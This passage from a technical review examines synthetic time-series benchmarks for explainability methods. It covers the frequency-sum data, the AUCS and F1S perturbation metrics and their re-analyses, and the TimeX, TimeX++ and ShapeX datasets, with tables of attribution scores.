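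Cells outside the mask carry no information about the class by themselves, but they can still help a network identify it. Each burst is added to a slow wave, and a network can subtract the wave more accurately if it also uses the wave's values on both sides of the burst.

### One configuration out of many

Turbé and colleagues describe the data as a family of datasets in which users can adjust the number of channels, series length, class imbalance and discriminative features. But the article and its supplement report results for only one synthetic configuration, and the accompanying data archive, *Dataset* (2023), holds one synthetic dataset alongside the engine and heartbeat recordings. The 2022 version included three variants of the chaotic data, which differed only in the added noise.

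The effects of most settings can therefore only be inferred from the recipe. Many settings affect the network and the attribution method differently, and some also change how well the mask matches what the network uses.

### Channels and length

Adding channels gives the bursts more possible locations and adds distractors that the network must ignore. Going from six channels to 50 would raise the number of possible channel pairs for the bursts from 15 to 1,225, and the average number of square waves from two to 24.

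Adding channels affects the attribution method mainly by increasing the number of cells. One random order in Shapley Value Sampling takes about 3,000 runs of the network with six channels and 25,000 with 50. KernelSHAP fits one coefficient per cell, so with more cells the same number of runs gives a rougher map. The maps could therefore get worse even if the network handles the extra channels well, because enough runs would take too much computation.

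The prevalence also falls, from 6.7% with six channels to 0.8% with 50, which alone would lower raw precision, as in XTSC-Bench. Isolating the effect of the number of channels would require keeping the expected number of distractors constant and normalising the scores.

*Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo, 2024) used a version with four channels, which raises the prevalence to 10%. The recipe mentions no square waves, so this version seems to differ from the original in two settings. The paper's transformer reached 92% accuracy, about the same as the 92.9% with six channels.

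Lengthening the series while keeping the bursts at 100 steps has little effect on an ideal classifier, which only has to find the same bursts in a longer recording, but it affects real networks to different degrees. A recurrent network must retain information over more steps, and the earlier Maryland experiments showed that this can badly weaken an LSTM's gradients. The CNN that Turbé and colleagues used averages its filter responses over time. A burst fills 20% of a 500-step channel but 5% of a 2,000-step one, so its contribution to the average falls to a quarter. A transformer still has direct access to every step, but the number of comparisons between steps grows from 250,000 to 4 million.

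### The threshold and the class balance

The simplest way to unbalance the classes is to move the threshold. This makes high accuracy easier to reach and weaker as evidence:

| Threshold | Share of class 1 | Accuracy of always giving the commoner class | Best accuracy from one burst | Samples in which one burst settles the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 51.2% | 51.2% | 75.0% | 4.8% |
| 70 | 29.5% | 70.5% | 77.7% | 42.8% |
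| 80 | 13.7% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 73.8% |

With a threshold of 80, a network that ignores its input gets 86.3% accuracy, and one that uses a single burst can classify only one more of the 1,681 pairs correctly. The last column shows how the mask describes what a network needs less accurately. At this threshold, any burst below 30 Hz guarantees class 0, because the other burst cannot exceed 50 Hz. Almost three quarters of samples contain such a burst. A network could ignore the other burst in all of these samples and still classify them correctly, but a map that correctly reported this would lose recall.

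Keeping the threshold at 60 and discarding some samples from one class can avoid the problem. A classifier that always predicted the more common class would still score well, but the relation between the frequencies and the class would stay the same.

A sample is also harder to classify when its sum is close to the threshold. A network that estimated the sum of the two frequencies with a typical error of 2.5 Hz would classify about 95% of samples correctly, and nearly all of its mistakes would be on samples with sums close to 60. The accuracies that Turbé and colleagues report are consistent with this kind of error, although other kinds could produce the same figures. The networks did better on their training samples, at 97.7% to 99.6%, so more training data might reduce the errors without any change to the recipe.

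A sample's distance from the threshold affects perturbation metrics even when the map is correct. In a sample with bursts at 45 and 50 Hz, overwriting the 45 Hz burst may hardly change the network's output, because the remaining 50 Hz burst is enough for class 1. In a sample with bursts at 30 and 31 Hz, the burst that remains is not enough to determine the class. Wei and colleagues point out that the drop in output depends on both the quality of the map and the sensitivity of the sample.

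Wei and colleagues tested this by training a transformer whose confidence had to reflect the distance. The possible sums run from 20 to 100, so a sum of 40, which is a quarter of the way along, had a target probability of 75% for class 0. With this training, overwriting the top-ranked cells caused large drops in more samples. They report that the ranking of the attribution methods did not change.

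### Other discriminative features

Changing the discriminative features means changing the rule that connects the bursts to the class. A rule based on the bursts' amplitude would have the same weakness as the Maryland data, because a network can estimate amplitude from the spread of the values without using their order. A rule based on one burst would no longer require the network to combine channels.

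Adding a third burst and raising the threshold to 90 forces the network to combine three channels and increases the prevalence to 10%. But a classifier that ignores one of the three bursts can reach about 79% accuracy, compared with 75% when it ignores one of two. Planting more features therefore does not make accuracy a more reliable sign that the network uses all of them.

### The length of the bursts

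A burst lasts 0.2 seconds, which is 2 cycles at 10 Hz and 10 cycles at 50 Hz. Over that time, two bursts whose frequencies differ by 1 Hz drift apart by only a fifth of a cycle. Halving the burst length to 50 steps reduces the drift to a tenth of a cycle, and a 10 Hz burst is then a single wave on top of a background that may have a frequency of 5 Hz.

Noise makes the frequency of a short burst even harder to estimate. By a standard result in signal processing, the smallest achievable error in estimating a sine wave's frequency is proportional to the noise's standard deviation and inversely proportional to the burst's length raised to the power 1.5. Halving the length therefore multiplies this error by about 2.8, while doubling the standard deviation doubles it.

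The CNN of Turbé and colleagues already works with fragments of the wave. It has three layers of filters, each 11 steps long, so a response in the last layer depends on 31 time steps. A full cycle at 10 Hz takes 50 steps. For any burst below about 16 Hz, no single response covers a whole cycle, and the network has to infer the frequency from the curvature of part of the wave. It still had the highest test accuracy of the three networks. Because it averages its responses over time, it probably uses most of each burst, so the full mask may suit it better than it would suit a network that can classify a burst from one short piece.

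Shorter bursts can make the mask more reliable but the task harder. A network can measure the frequency of a long burst accurately while ignoring most of its cells. In a short burst, it needs a larger share of them, so the cells it uses match the mask more closely. Halving the burst length reduces the attribution method's target from 200 cells to 100, but a low score is then more likely to result from an error in the method.

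### The distractor rate

The square waves prevent the network from treating every fast oscillation as a burst. A square wave at 20 Hz consists of a sine wave at 20 Hz plus weaker ones at 60 Hz, 100 Hz and so on, so a filter tuned to 20 Hz responds to both a burst and a square-wave distractor. To tell them apart, the network also has to use the square wave's sharp edges or higher frequencies.

At a rate of 0.5, each sample has zero to four square waves. One sample in 16 has none, and one in 16 has four. At a rate of 1, every sample has four, which gives the network more distractors to ignore but also makes their number predictable.

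Distractors make the test of an attribution method more informative. Without them, a program that marked every fast oscillation would find the bursts perfectly without access to the network, much as the edge detector of Adebayo and colleagues produced convincing saliency maps. If the square waves last as long as the bursts, the same program would put about half of its marks in the wrong place with two square waves per sample, and two thirds at a rate of 1.

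Attribution to a square wave can be correct, however. If a network sometimes confuses the two shapes, the square wave influences its output, and a correct map should show this. The mask marks these cells as 0, so the method would lose precision because of the network's error. To check whether the error comes from the method or the network, one can remove the square wave from the sample and see whether the output changes.

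### Noise

The original recipe contains no noise. Wei and colleagues added Gaussian noise to their four-channel version at signal-to-noise ratios of 20, 15 and 10 decibels, and trained new networks for each noise level. The signal has 100 times the power of the noise at 20 decibels and ten times at 10 decibels.

Even the strongest of these noise levels hardly limits how accurate a classifier could be, although it may still affect what a network learns. If the bursts have an amplitude of 1 and the signal's power is averaged over the whole sample, the noise at 10 decibels has a standard deviation of about 0.13. The best possible estimate of a burst's frequency would then be off by roughly 0.05 Hz, far less than the 1 Hz steps between the possible frequencies. The noise also moves every background cell away from the baseline at random, so methods such as Integrated Gradients can assign small,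 meaningless scores to more cells.

Wei and colleagues conclude that Shapley Value Sampling is the most robust to noise, but their published table doesn't show how much noise worsens any method's results. The table averages results over the clean case and the three noisy ones. It also rescales each metric so that the best of the six methods gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If noise had halved every method's score, the rescaled numbers would be the same. The spread around the averages suggests that the relative standing of some methods is unstable. On the transformer, DeepLiftSHAP has a rescaled AUCS of 0.84 with a standard deviation of 0.25, compared with 0.95 and 0.06 for Shapley Value Sampling. Separate results for each noise level would show whether DeepLiftSHAP does worse relative to the other methods as noise increases.

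## Six attribution methods on three networks: the frequency-sum results and their re-analysis

On the frequency-sum data, Turbé and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, DeepLiftSHAP, GradientSHAP, KernelSHAP and Shapley Value Sampling. They applied each method to a CNN, a bidirectional LSTM (Bi-LSTM) and a transformer. All three networks scored well above the 75% accuracy that is possible from a single burst, so a good map should mark both bursts in many samples. Turbé and colleagues evaluated the maps by overwriting cells and measuring how far the network's output fell. They did not compare the maps with the generator's mask, which records where the bursts are, but a group at University College Dublin did so a year later.

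### Noise in training and in testing

Turbé and colleagues also overwrote parts of the training data with noise, so that the overwritten test samples would resemble the data the network was trained on. For each batch, they drew a random share between 0 and 80% and a random block length between 1 and 7 time steps, then replaced that share of the series with noise blocks of that length. The noise had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, like the normalised data. They based both limits on the maps, where positive scores rarely covered more than 80% of a sample and unbroken runs of high scores were about as short as the noise blocks.

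Their conclusion that any fall in output during the test must reflect lost information goes too far, because the noise is placed at random in training but according to the attribution map in the test. With a good map, the test can replace a whole 100-step burst with noise and leave the rest of the series intact, which random blocks of up to seven steps would almost never do. The network was trained on similar stretches of noise, but not in this arrangement.

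The test has five steps:

1. Compute the map for the probability that the network gives to a class.
2. Keep only the cells with positive scores. A negative score means that the cell counts against the class.
3. Overwrite the highest-scoring 5% of these cells with noise, then 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, and finally all of them.
4. Each time, record the relative fall in the network's output, S̃ = (S(X) − S(X̄)) / S(X), where S(X) is the probability for the intact sample and S(X̄) the probability for the damaged one.
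5. Repeat the procedure starting from the lowest positive scores.

The main score, AUCS-top (AUCS for short), is the area under the curve of S̃ against Ñ, the share of all cells overwritten:

AUCS-top = ∫₀¹ S̃ dÑ

The curve stops after the last cell with a positive score. Turbé and colleagues extend it to 100% of the cells at the height of the last measured drop, which gives a larger area to maps that achieve a large drop with few cells. Suppose the curves for two maps rise in a straight line to a drop of 0.9. If one map has positive scores on 10% of the cells and the other on 50%, the areas under their extended curves are 0.86 and 0.68.

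The other score, F1S, also uses the area for the lowest-scoring cells, which should be small:

F1S = AUCS-top × (1 − AUCS-bottom) / (AUCS-top + 1 − AUCS-bottom)

Turbé and colleagues call this a harmonic mean, but it lacks the factor of 2 in the harmonic mean of two numbers, so a perfect map gets 0.5 instead of 1. This does not affect the ranking of the methods.

The published F1S values are lower still, with a maximum of 0.303 on the synthetic data. They were probably computed from the curve without its extension. The formula cannot turn a positive AUCS into a negative F1S, but on the heartbeat data KernelSHAP has an AUCS of 0.025 and an F1S of −0.006 for the CNN. Without the extension, the top area cannot exceed the share of cells with positive scores, so if half the cells have positive scores, F1S cannot exceed one third.

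### The results by network

These are the AUCS values on the synthetic data:

| Method | Bi-LSTM | CNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley Value Sampling | 0.554 | 0.757 | 0.943 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.480 | 0.659 | 0.929 |
| DeepLiftSHAP | 0.439 | 0.717 | 0.800 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.392 | 0.673 | 0.943 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.381 | 0.626 | 0.652 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.291 | 0.335 | 0.362 |
| Random scores | 0.302 | 0.312 | 0.407 |

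Shapley Value Sampling comes first on every network, although GradientSHAP ties with it on the transformer. The F1S rankings are almost the same, but DeepLiftSHAP leads on the CNN, by 0.284 to 0.276. Shapley Value Sampling is also the slowest of the six. Judging by these results, the best faster substitutes are Integrated Gradients for the Bi-LSTM, DeepLiftSHAP for the CNN, and either GradientSHAP or Integrated Gradients for the transformer. Each column describes a single trained network, so retraining could erase or reverse small gaps.

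KernelSHAP does slightly worse than random scores on the Bi-LSTM and the transformer, and slightly better on the CNN. This contradicts the article's statement that overwriting the top-ranked cells always lowers the output more than overwriting random ones.

Part of the difference between methods comes from their baselines. Turbé and colleagues used a single average sample as the baseline for DeepLIFT, and 50 random test samples for DeepLiftSHAP, its multi-baseline version. This change alone raised AUCS by 0.06 on the Bi-LSTM, 0.09 on the CNN and 0.15 on the transformer. GradientSHAP also used the 50 samples, while the remaining methods used the average.

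### Larger drops than missing information can explain

The transformer's top score, an AUCS of 0.943, is surprisingly high. A two-class network that has lost all useful information should give each class a probability of about 50%, a drop of 0.5 if it was certain before. Here the output for the original class fell, on average, to less than 6% of its starting value, so the damaged samples made the network confident of the opposite class.

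Losing one burst can mislead even an ideal classifier, one that treats overwritten cells as missing and reports exact probabilities. For example, suppose a class 1 sample has bursts at 20 and 45 Hz. If the 45 Hz burst is overwritten, only 11 of the 41 possible partners for the 20 Hz burst would give class 1, so the classifier's probability for class 1 falls from 100% to 27%. Overwriting both bursts gives 51%. Choosing the more damaging option for each of the 1,681 frequency pairs gives an average drop of 58 percentage points.

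On the CNN and the transformer, every method except KernelSHAP scored above 0.58. These two networks therefore became more confident of the wrong class than the remaining information justified, even though they were trained with noise, possibly because they respond to a partly overwritten burst as if it had a different frequency. A high AUCS still shows that the method found cells that strongly affect the output, but some of that effect comes from the network's reaction to damaged input.

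This makes it hard to compare scores between networks. Shapley Value Sampling may have described the transformer better than the Bi-LSTM, or the transformer may simply have changed its predicted class more readily when the input was damaged. The higher random baseline on the transformer fits the second explanation. Subtracting the baseline would not show which explanation is right, because a network can tolerate scattered damage and still be very sensitive to damage concentrated in the bursts. Test accuracy doesn't explain the order of the scores either, since the transformer had the lowest accuracy (92.9%) and the highest AUCS.

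Comparisons within a column are safer because the network and the samples are the same, but changes in ranking between columns are also somewhat informative. GradientSHAP is fourth on the Bi-LSTM, third on the CNN and tied for first on the transformer. If the transformer were merely more sensitive to all damage, its scores would be higher but the order should stay roughly the same. The best method seems to depend on the network, although confirming this would require repeated training runs.

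### Are the scores proportionate?

AUCS and F1S depend mainly on the order of the scores. Turbé and colleagues also checked whether their sizes mean anything: if a group of cells holds 30% of the total positive score, does overwriting it cause 30% of the total drop? They define the time information content, TIC, as the share of the positive score that the overwritten cells hold. They then compare it with the adjusted drop:

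S̃_A(k) = drop after overwriting the top k% / drop after overwriting all positive cells

Each of the six methods' scores are meant to add up to the network's output, apart from a constant. If overwriting a cell removed exactly its score from the output, S̃_A would equal TIC at every k, and the curve of S̃_A against TIC would be a straight diagonal. A curve above the diagonal means the method gave the top cells too little of the score, and a curve below means it gave them too much.

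None of the methods followed the diagonal, and the deviations varied with the network and the dataset. Turbé and colleagues conclude that the scores work as a ranking. A cell with a score of 0.1 matters more than one with 0.05, but it need not account for 10% of the prediction.

Correct scores can also fail this check, so the result counts less against the methods than it seems to. For example, if a network outputs 1 when at least one of two cells is intact and 0 otherwise, each cell has a Shapley value of 0.5. Overwriting the first cell removes half of the total score but leaves the output at 1, and overwriting the second then lowers the output to 0. Matching the diagonal requires each cell to contribute independently of the others. The class in the frequency-sum data depends on two bursts together, so a network that has learned the task is unlikely to meet this condition. The evaluation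 also replaces cells with noise, while the methods calculate their scores relative to a baseline.

### A re-analysis with the mask

Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024), in *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series*, compared maps directly with the positions of the bursts. They extended the public code with two channels that never contain a burst, so each sample had eight channels and 4,000 cells, of which the mask covers 5%. They trained four classifiers on 7,500 samples and tested them on 1,000:

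- ResNet, a deep CNN in which each layer's input is added to its output, was 86.8% accurate.
- dResNet, a variant that receives the channels in several shifted orders so that it can learn how they relate, was 93.2% accurate.
- MiniRocket, which applies many convolution filters and passes the results to a simple linear classifier, was 92.9% accurate.
- ConvTran, a transformer with position codes designed for time series, was 96.7% accurate.

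Linear classifiers that treated the raw cells as unrelated variables reached at most 51.9%, which confirms that the task requires more than individual cell values.

The group added several attribution methods. Feature ablation is occlusion applied to one cell at a time, and feature permutation replaces a cell's value with the value from another sample. dCAM works only on CNNs that average their filter responses, which here means only dResNet. Unlike Turbé and colleagues, the group did not add noise to the training data.

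The table gives the AUC-PR against the mask. Where it has two numbers, the second is for maps with one score per group of time steps, explained below:

| Method | ResNet | dResNet | MiniRocket | ConvTran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.168 → 0.401 | 0.154 → 0.523 | 0.186 → 0.465 | 0.370 → 0.464 |
| Feature permutation | 0.130 → 0.356 | 0.127 → 0.458 | 0.182 → 0.403 | 0.306 → 0.438 |
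| Shapley Value Sampling | 0.175 → 0.544 | 0.131 → 0.584 | 0.088 → 0.477 | 0.194 → 0.457 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.052 → 0.154 | 0.051 → 0.227 | 0.052 → 0.131 | 0.052 → 0.161 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.153 | – | – | 0.270 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.149 | – | – | 0.242 |
| DeepLiftSHAP | 0.102 | – | – | 0.233 |
| Gradient | 0.067 | – | – | 0.197 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.074 | – | – | 0.100 |
| dCAM | – | 0.396 | – | – |
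| Random scores | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

With one score per cell, most methods beat random scores, but none comes close to 1. KernelSHAP is at chance level on all four classifiers, consistent with its poor results in 2023. Serramazza and colleagues say that Shapley Value Sampling is generally the best of the methods that both studies tested, since it ranks first among them on three of the four classifiers. But on MiniRocket and dResNet, the only other method from the 2023 list was KernelSHAP. In the two full comparisons, Shapley Value Sampling narrowly came first on ResNet but scored below Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and DeepLiftSHAP on ConvTran. GradientSHAP, which tied for best on the 2023 transformer, did poorly on both.

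The maps did better at the level of whole channels. When scores were averaged over time and samples, every method except KernelSHAP gave its lowest scores to the two channels that never contain a burst.

### Why the ranking went flat

Serramazza and colleagues then applied the AUCS procedure to the same maps, again without noise in training. The scores hardly differed from random, ranging from 0.367 to 0.380 on ResNet (random: 0.371) and from 0.439 to 0.463 on ConvTran (random: 0.444).

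All four classifiers soon assigned every damaged sample to class 0. Samples from class 1 lose almost all of their score, while samples from class 0 lose nothing. The average drop in a balanced test set therefore approaches 0.5, regardless of what the attribution map marks.

In the first version of their paper, from June 2024, Serramazza and colleagues wrote that they could not reproduce the original results and that the procedure sometimes gives a "meaningless" ranking. In the August version, they write that the failure occurred without the noise training, and they call the ranking flat. The experiment therefore tests the procedure without a required step, and it supports Turbé and colleagues' decision to include that step. But requiring noise training means that one cannot apply the procedure to a classifier that somebody else has already trained, and Serramazza and colleagues say that the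 noise lowers the accuracy of classifiers such as MiniRocket.

They instead try several replacement values: standard noise, zero, the mean of all values, the mean of the same cell across samples, and noise matched to each of those two means and the corresponding spread. They keep only the replacements for which AUCS is at least 15% above the random baseline, and average the results. On the synthetic data, only zero and the two means met this threshold. With these, feature ablation reached 0.607 on ResNet, compared with 0.321 for random scores, and 0.619 on ConvTran, compared with 0.433.

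The new scores do separate the methods, but the procedure has weaknesses of its own:

- The 15% rule keeps only replacements that make some method look better than chance, so it cannot reveal that a set of methods is no better than chance.
- The three surviving replacements gave almost identical scores, with a standard deviation above 0.01 in only one case. The waves average out to about zero, so all three probably insert nearly the same value.
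- Feature ablation came first on all four classifiers, but it computes its scores by replacing cells and measuring the drop, which is also what the test does.

Serramazza and colleagues say the new ranking agrees better with the mask, especially on ResNet. The rank correlation between the AUCS and AUC-PR orders in their tables is about 0.75 on ResNet and 0.83 on ConvTran. On ResNet, Shapley Value Sampling ranks first according to the mask but sixth of nine according to AUCS.

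The metrics conflict most for dCAM on dResNet. Its AUC-PR of 0.396 is more than twice that of any other method with one score per cell, but its AUCS of 0.393 is almost equal to the random value of 0.391. Its map located the bursts best but was almost useless for choosing cells to overwrite. Feature ablation has the opposite pattern, with an AUC-PR of 0.154 and an AUCS of 0.667. Despite its low AUCS, dCAM had the highest F1S on this network. The paper does not explain the conflict.

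The choice of noise can also change which method ranks first. On recordings of people doing an overhead press, with ConvTran as the classifier, Shapley Value Sampling ranked first under standard noise (0.871), feature permutation under noise matched to each cell (0.654), and feature ablation under noise matched to the whole dataset (0.699). All three scores were far above their random baselines, so the 15% rule would not have flagged a problem. These classifiers were trained without noise, so the experiment does not show that the original procedure is equally unstable.

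### Scoring chunks instead of cells

Serramazza and colleagues blame the low AUC-PR values on the large number of cells. They divided each channel into 5, 10, 15 or 20 equal chunks and gave every cell in a chunk the same score. The classifier still receives the full series, but the attribution method replaces whole chunks. With eight channels, the attribution method scores 40 to 160 chunks instead of 4,000 cells.

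AUC-PR, averaged over the four chunk sizes, rose for every method and classifier (second numbers in the table). Shapley Value Sampling gained the most. On dResNet, its AUC-PR rose from 0.131 to 0.584 and its running time fell from 53 hours to about 7 minutes.

The classifiers were unchanged, so a gap between the mask and what the classifier uses cannot fully explain the low scores for single cells. Some of the error came from the maps. KernelSHAP's improvement suggests that it had too few runs with single cells. On MiniRocket with single cells, feature ablation needs one run per cell and took 42 minutes, while KernelSHAP took 4, so KernelSHAP probably had only a few hundred runs to estimate 4,000 coefficients. Its poor results reflect the small number of runs more than the principle behind the method.

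Chunking also gives the methods information about the answer, because chunks and bursts are both unbroken stretches of a single channel. A burst lasts 100 steps and a chunk 25 to 100. Spreading a score over a whole chunk will improve the overlap even if the method found only a few of the burst's cells. The blur filter in Song and colleagues' image experiments had a similar effect. To test how much the shape of the chunks matters, one could compute scores for single cells and then average them within each chunk. If the averaged maps did almost as well as the chunked ones, most of the gain would come from the shape.

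The best chunk size only partly supports this concern about shape. For Shapley Value Sampling on ResNet, AUCS was 0.637 with 5 chunks, 0.677 with 10, 0.691 with 15 and 0.528 with 20. With 5 chunks, each chunk is exactly as long as a burst, but a burst starts at a random position and usually straddles two chunks. Smaller chunks fit the edges of a burst better but give the method more units to score.

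Raw AUCS values for chunks and single cells are not comparable. On ConvTran, feature ablation fell from 0.619 to 0.594 with chunks, but the random baseline fell much further, from 0.433 to 0.260, so feature ablation's margin over the baseline grew from 0.19 to 0.33.

### Good on average, or good on every sample?

These scores are all averages over the test set, but a doctor who wants to know why a network flagged one patient needs a method that works on that patient's recording. Wei and colleagues therefore studied how much the drop in output varies between samples. On their four-channel version of the data, overwriting the top 15% of cells with positive DeepLiftSHAP attributions gave an average drop of 0.66. The drop was large in some samples, where the marked cells sat inside the bursts, but the output barely changed in others, where the marked cells were scattered over the whole series.

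They describe the distribution of drops with two standard statistics. Let κᵢ be the average of (drop − mean drop)ⁱ over all samples. Then

skewness = κ₃ / κ₂^1.5

excess kurtosis = κ₄ / κ₂² − 3

Skewness is negative, the desired result, when most samples have large drops and a few have smaller ones. Excess kurtosis is high when most drops lie close together, apart from a few outliers. Wei and colleagues compute both for every share of overwritten cells, rescale them from 0 to 1, and take the areas under the resulting curves. They subtract the skewness area from 1 so that higher is better for both.

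Kurtosis can be the same for a method that nearly always works and one that nearly always fails. If 90 samples have a drop of 1 and ten have a drop of 0, the skewness is −2.7 and the excess kurtosis is 5.1. Swapping the drops of the two groups changes the sign of the skewness but not the kurtosis. As a result, KernelSHAP, whose drops cluster near zero, beat Shapley Value Sampling on the kurtosis score in the results averaged over clean and noisy data, by 0.97 to 0.76 for the CNN and by 0.99 to 0.65 for the Bi-LSTM. Wei and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend using the new metrics only for methods that already do well on average.

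Their main finding is that methods with good averages are generally also more consistent. On the transformer trained on clean data, DeepLiftSHAP had the best average and was the most consistent. Shapley Value Sampling and DeepLIFT had nearly as good averages but were clearly less consistent, because one had to overwrite more cells before most samples showed a large drop.

This order differs from the 2023 results, in which Shapley Value Sampling and GradientSHAP led on the transformer and DeepLIFT was fifth. The cause of the change is unclear, because the two studies used different numbers of channels and separately trained transformers, and the later description of the data includes no square waves. The order was more stable on the Bi-LSTM, where Shapley Value Sampling came first and Integrated Gradients second both in 2023 and in Wei and colleagues' average over clean and noisy data. KernelSHAP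 had the lowest average scores on all three networks in both studies.

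## Planted shapes, ordered sequences and quiet intervals

The frequency-sum data test one ability, which is to combine two oscillations. Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency*, built four smaller datasets that each call for a different one. They used them to test TimeX, an attribution method that they introduced in the same paper. Each dataset has four classes, 5,000 training samples, 1,000 test samples and 100 validation samples. The background is NARMA noise, which also appears in the Maryland benchmark. (The paper spells out the abbreviation as "non-autoregressive moving average", but it normally stands for nonlinear autoregressive moving average.)

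| Dataset | Channels × time steps | What sets the class | What the mask marks | Ability tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 1 × 50 | Spikes point up or down, every 10 or every 17 steps | The spikes | Judging the spacing |
| SeqComb-UV | 1 × 200 | Two rising stretches, two falling, one of each, or none | Both stretches | Combining two patterns |
| SeqComb-MV | 4 × 200 | The same, on randomly chosen channels | Both stretches, each on its own channel | Finding the right channel |
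| LowVar | 2 × 200 | The channel and the average value of a quiet stretch | The quiet stretch | Noticing low variance instead of a peak |

### What each dataset requires of a network

In FreqShapes, a network can tell the two spacings apart by counting spikes, because a series of 50 steps has room for five spikes at a spacing of 10 but only two or three at a spacing of 17. A network that measures the spacing needs only two neighbouring spikes and may leave the rest of the mask unused. A network could also check the cell ten steps after a spike. If that cell holds no spike, the spacing must be 17, and the deciding evidence lies outside the mask.

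The stretches in SeqComb are 10 to 20 steps long and never overlap. This is how the mask might look for a multivariate sample with one rising and one falling stretch:

| Time steps | 1–40 | 41–52 | 53–119 | 120–137 | 138–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 2 | 0 | 1 (rising) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (falling) | 0 |

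The mask covers 30 of the 800 cells. The faster variant of Temporal Saliency Rescaling would mark four blocks here instead of two. The univariate version puts both blocks on a single channel, where they fill 30 of 200 cells.

A network can classify every sample by checking whether it contains a rising stretch and whether it contains a falling one. Queen and colleagues say that the network has to identify both stretches, but it strictly needs to do so only for the mixed class. If a sample has two rising stretches, detecting either one is enough, so a correct map could leave half of the mask empty. The network also never has to learn which stretch came first, because no class consists of the same two stretches in reverse order.

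To make a LowVar sample, the generator replaces a random stretch of one channel with low-variance Gaussian noise. The noise has a mean of −1.5 or 1.5, and the two channels and two means give four classes. Queen and colleagues consider this a harder target because the stretch does not stand out as an anomaly, and they argue that a simple change-point detector could not find the explanation. The low variance can help a network find the stretch, but it is the same in all four classes, which differ only in mean and channel. LowVar therefore partly resembles the shifted blocks of the Maryland benchmark.

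### TimeX and TimeX++

Integrated Gradients works on one sample at a time and needs no training. So does Dynamask, although it has to search for a separate mask for each sample by pushing cells towards a baseline and watching the prediction; its designers first tested it on a function they had written themselves. TimeX instead trains a second network to produce the maps:

1. A generator takes in the series and gives every cell a probability of being kept. These probabilities are the attribution scores.
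2. TimeX draws a keep-or-drop decision for each cell. It hides the dropped cells from a transformer's attention or, where that is not possible, replaces them with noise that has the usual mean and spread for that cell.
3. A copy of the original network's encoder, the part that turns a series into an internal representation, processes the masked series.
4. Training adjusts the generator and the copy until the copy behaves like the original.

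The copy is there to avoid feeding unfamiliar inputs to the original network. "Behaves like" has two parts. The copy's predictions have to be consistent with the original's, and two samples that the original represents as similar should also be similar in the copy. For N samples, the second requirement is to minimise

L = (1/N²) Σᵢⱼ (D(zᵢ, zⱼ) − D(zᵢᴱ, zⱼᴱ))²

where zᵢ is the original's representation of sample i, zᵢᴱ is the copy's, and D is the cosine similarity. Both parts are necessary. On SeqComb-MV, TimeX reached an AUC-PR of 0.688 with both but only 0.076 and 0.079 with one of them alone.

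Two more penalties affect the maps. One pulls every probability towards a chosen value r, set to 0.5 in these tests. The other sums the differences between neighbouring time steps, which favours unbroken stretches.

In *TIMEX++*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) objected to using a copy of the network. People explaining a network may not have access to its weights, and a copy trained on masked series can learn to predict the class from the mask itself, much as Rong and colleagues' network did from the shapes of the holes in photographs. TimeX++ therefore keeps the original network and adds a conditioner, which turns the masked series into a complete series resembling the training data. The original network should then give nearly the same output as before.

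The conditioner receives the full series as well as the mask, so it could itself leak information from cells that the mask is supposed to hide. A penalty keeps its output close to a version of the series in which noise fills the hidden cells. When Liu and colleagues removed this penalty, AUC-PR on heartbeat recordings fell from 0.660 to 0.152. A leak would explain the fall, since the mask no longer matters if the conditioner can restore the hidden values.

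These are the AUC-PR scores with a transformer. The last two values for TimeX++ are calculated from the percentage gains that Liu and colleagues report:

| Method | FreqShapes | SeqComb-UV | SeqComb-MV | LowVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.752 | 0.576 | 0.330 | 0.869 |
| Dynamask | 0.220 | 0.442 | 0.314 | 0.139 |
| TimeX | 0.832 | 0.712 | 0.688 | 0.867 |
| TimeX++ | 0.891 | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.947 |

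The two SeqComb columns are hard to compare directly because the mask covers about 15% of the cells in the univariate version and under 4% in the multivariate one. After normalisation, TimeX scores 0.66 on the univariate version and 0.68 on the multivariate one, so the extra channels do not lower its score. Integrated Gradients drops from 0.50 to 0.30. That drop fits the Maryland finding that ordinary methods locate the right moment more easily than the right channel.

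On LowVar, Integrated Gradients scores slightly higher than TimeX. Integrated Gradients uses a baseline of zero, so it can assign high scores to a stretch of values near 1.5 or −1.5 whether or not the network responds to the stretch's low variance. Dynamask does badly on LowVar, but the tables have no row for random scores, so we can't tell how close it came to chance without knowing the length of the low-variance stretches.

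Both papers also report an "area under recall" (AUR), which deserves little weight. It averages recall over all cut-offs between 0 and 1. Each planted cell contributes its own score to that average, so AUR is the mean score inside the mask. Cells outside the mask don't affect it, and a map with a 1 in every cell gets a perfect result. When Queen and colleagues trained TimeX on SeqComb-MV with only the similarity requirement, the maps were almost useless, yet their AUR was 0.500, higher than the full method's 0.387. The AUR was probably 0.500 because training pulls every probability towards 0.5.

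Queen and colleagues repeated their experiments with an LSTM and a CNN and report that TimeX still performed best, but a competing group got a different result in its tests.

### ShapeX and the question of amplitude

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) argued in *SHAPEX* that a method that marks extreme values will do well on datasets such as FreqShapes, because the planted spikes are far from the average value. In real recordings, the pattern that matters may be no higher than its surroundings, as with the P and T waves that doctors examine in a heartbeat.

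They generated four datasets, each with 800 time steps, one channel, two classes, 10,000 training samples and 2,000 test samples. The generator inserts short recurring shapes called motifs. The number of motifs determines the class in two datasets, and the type of motif determines it in the other two. In each pair, the motifs have the same amplitude as the background in one dataset and a much higher amplitude in the other. The mask is less reliable when the number of motifs determines the class, because the class with fewer motifs is distinguished partly by missing motifs, which a mask cannot mark.

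ShapeX, their attribution method, scores whole segments instead of single time steps:

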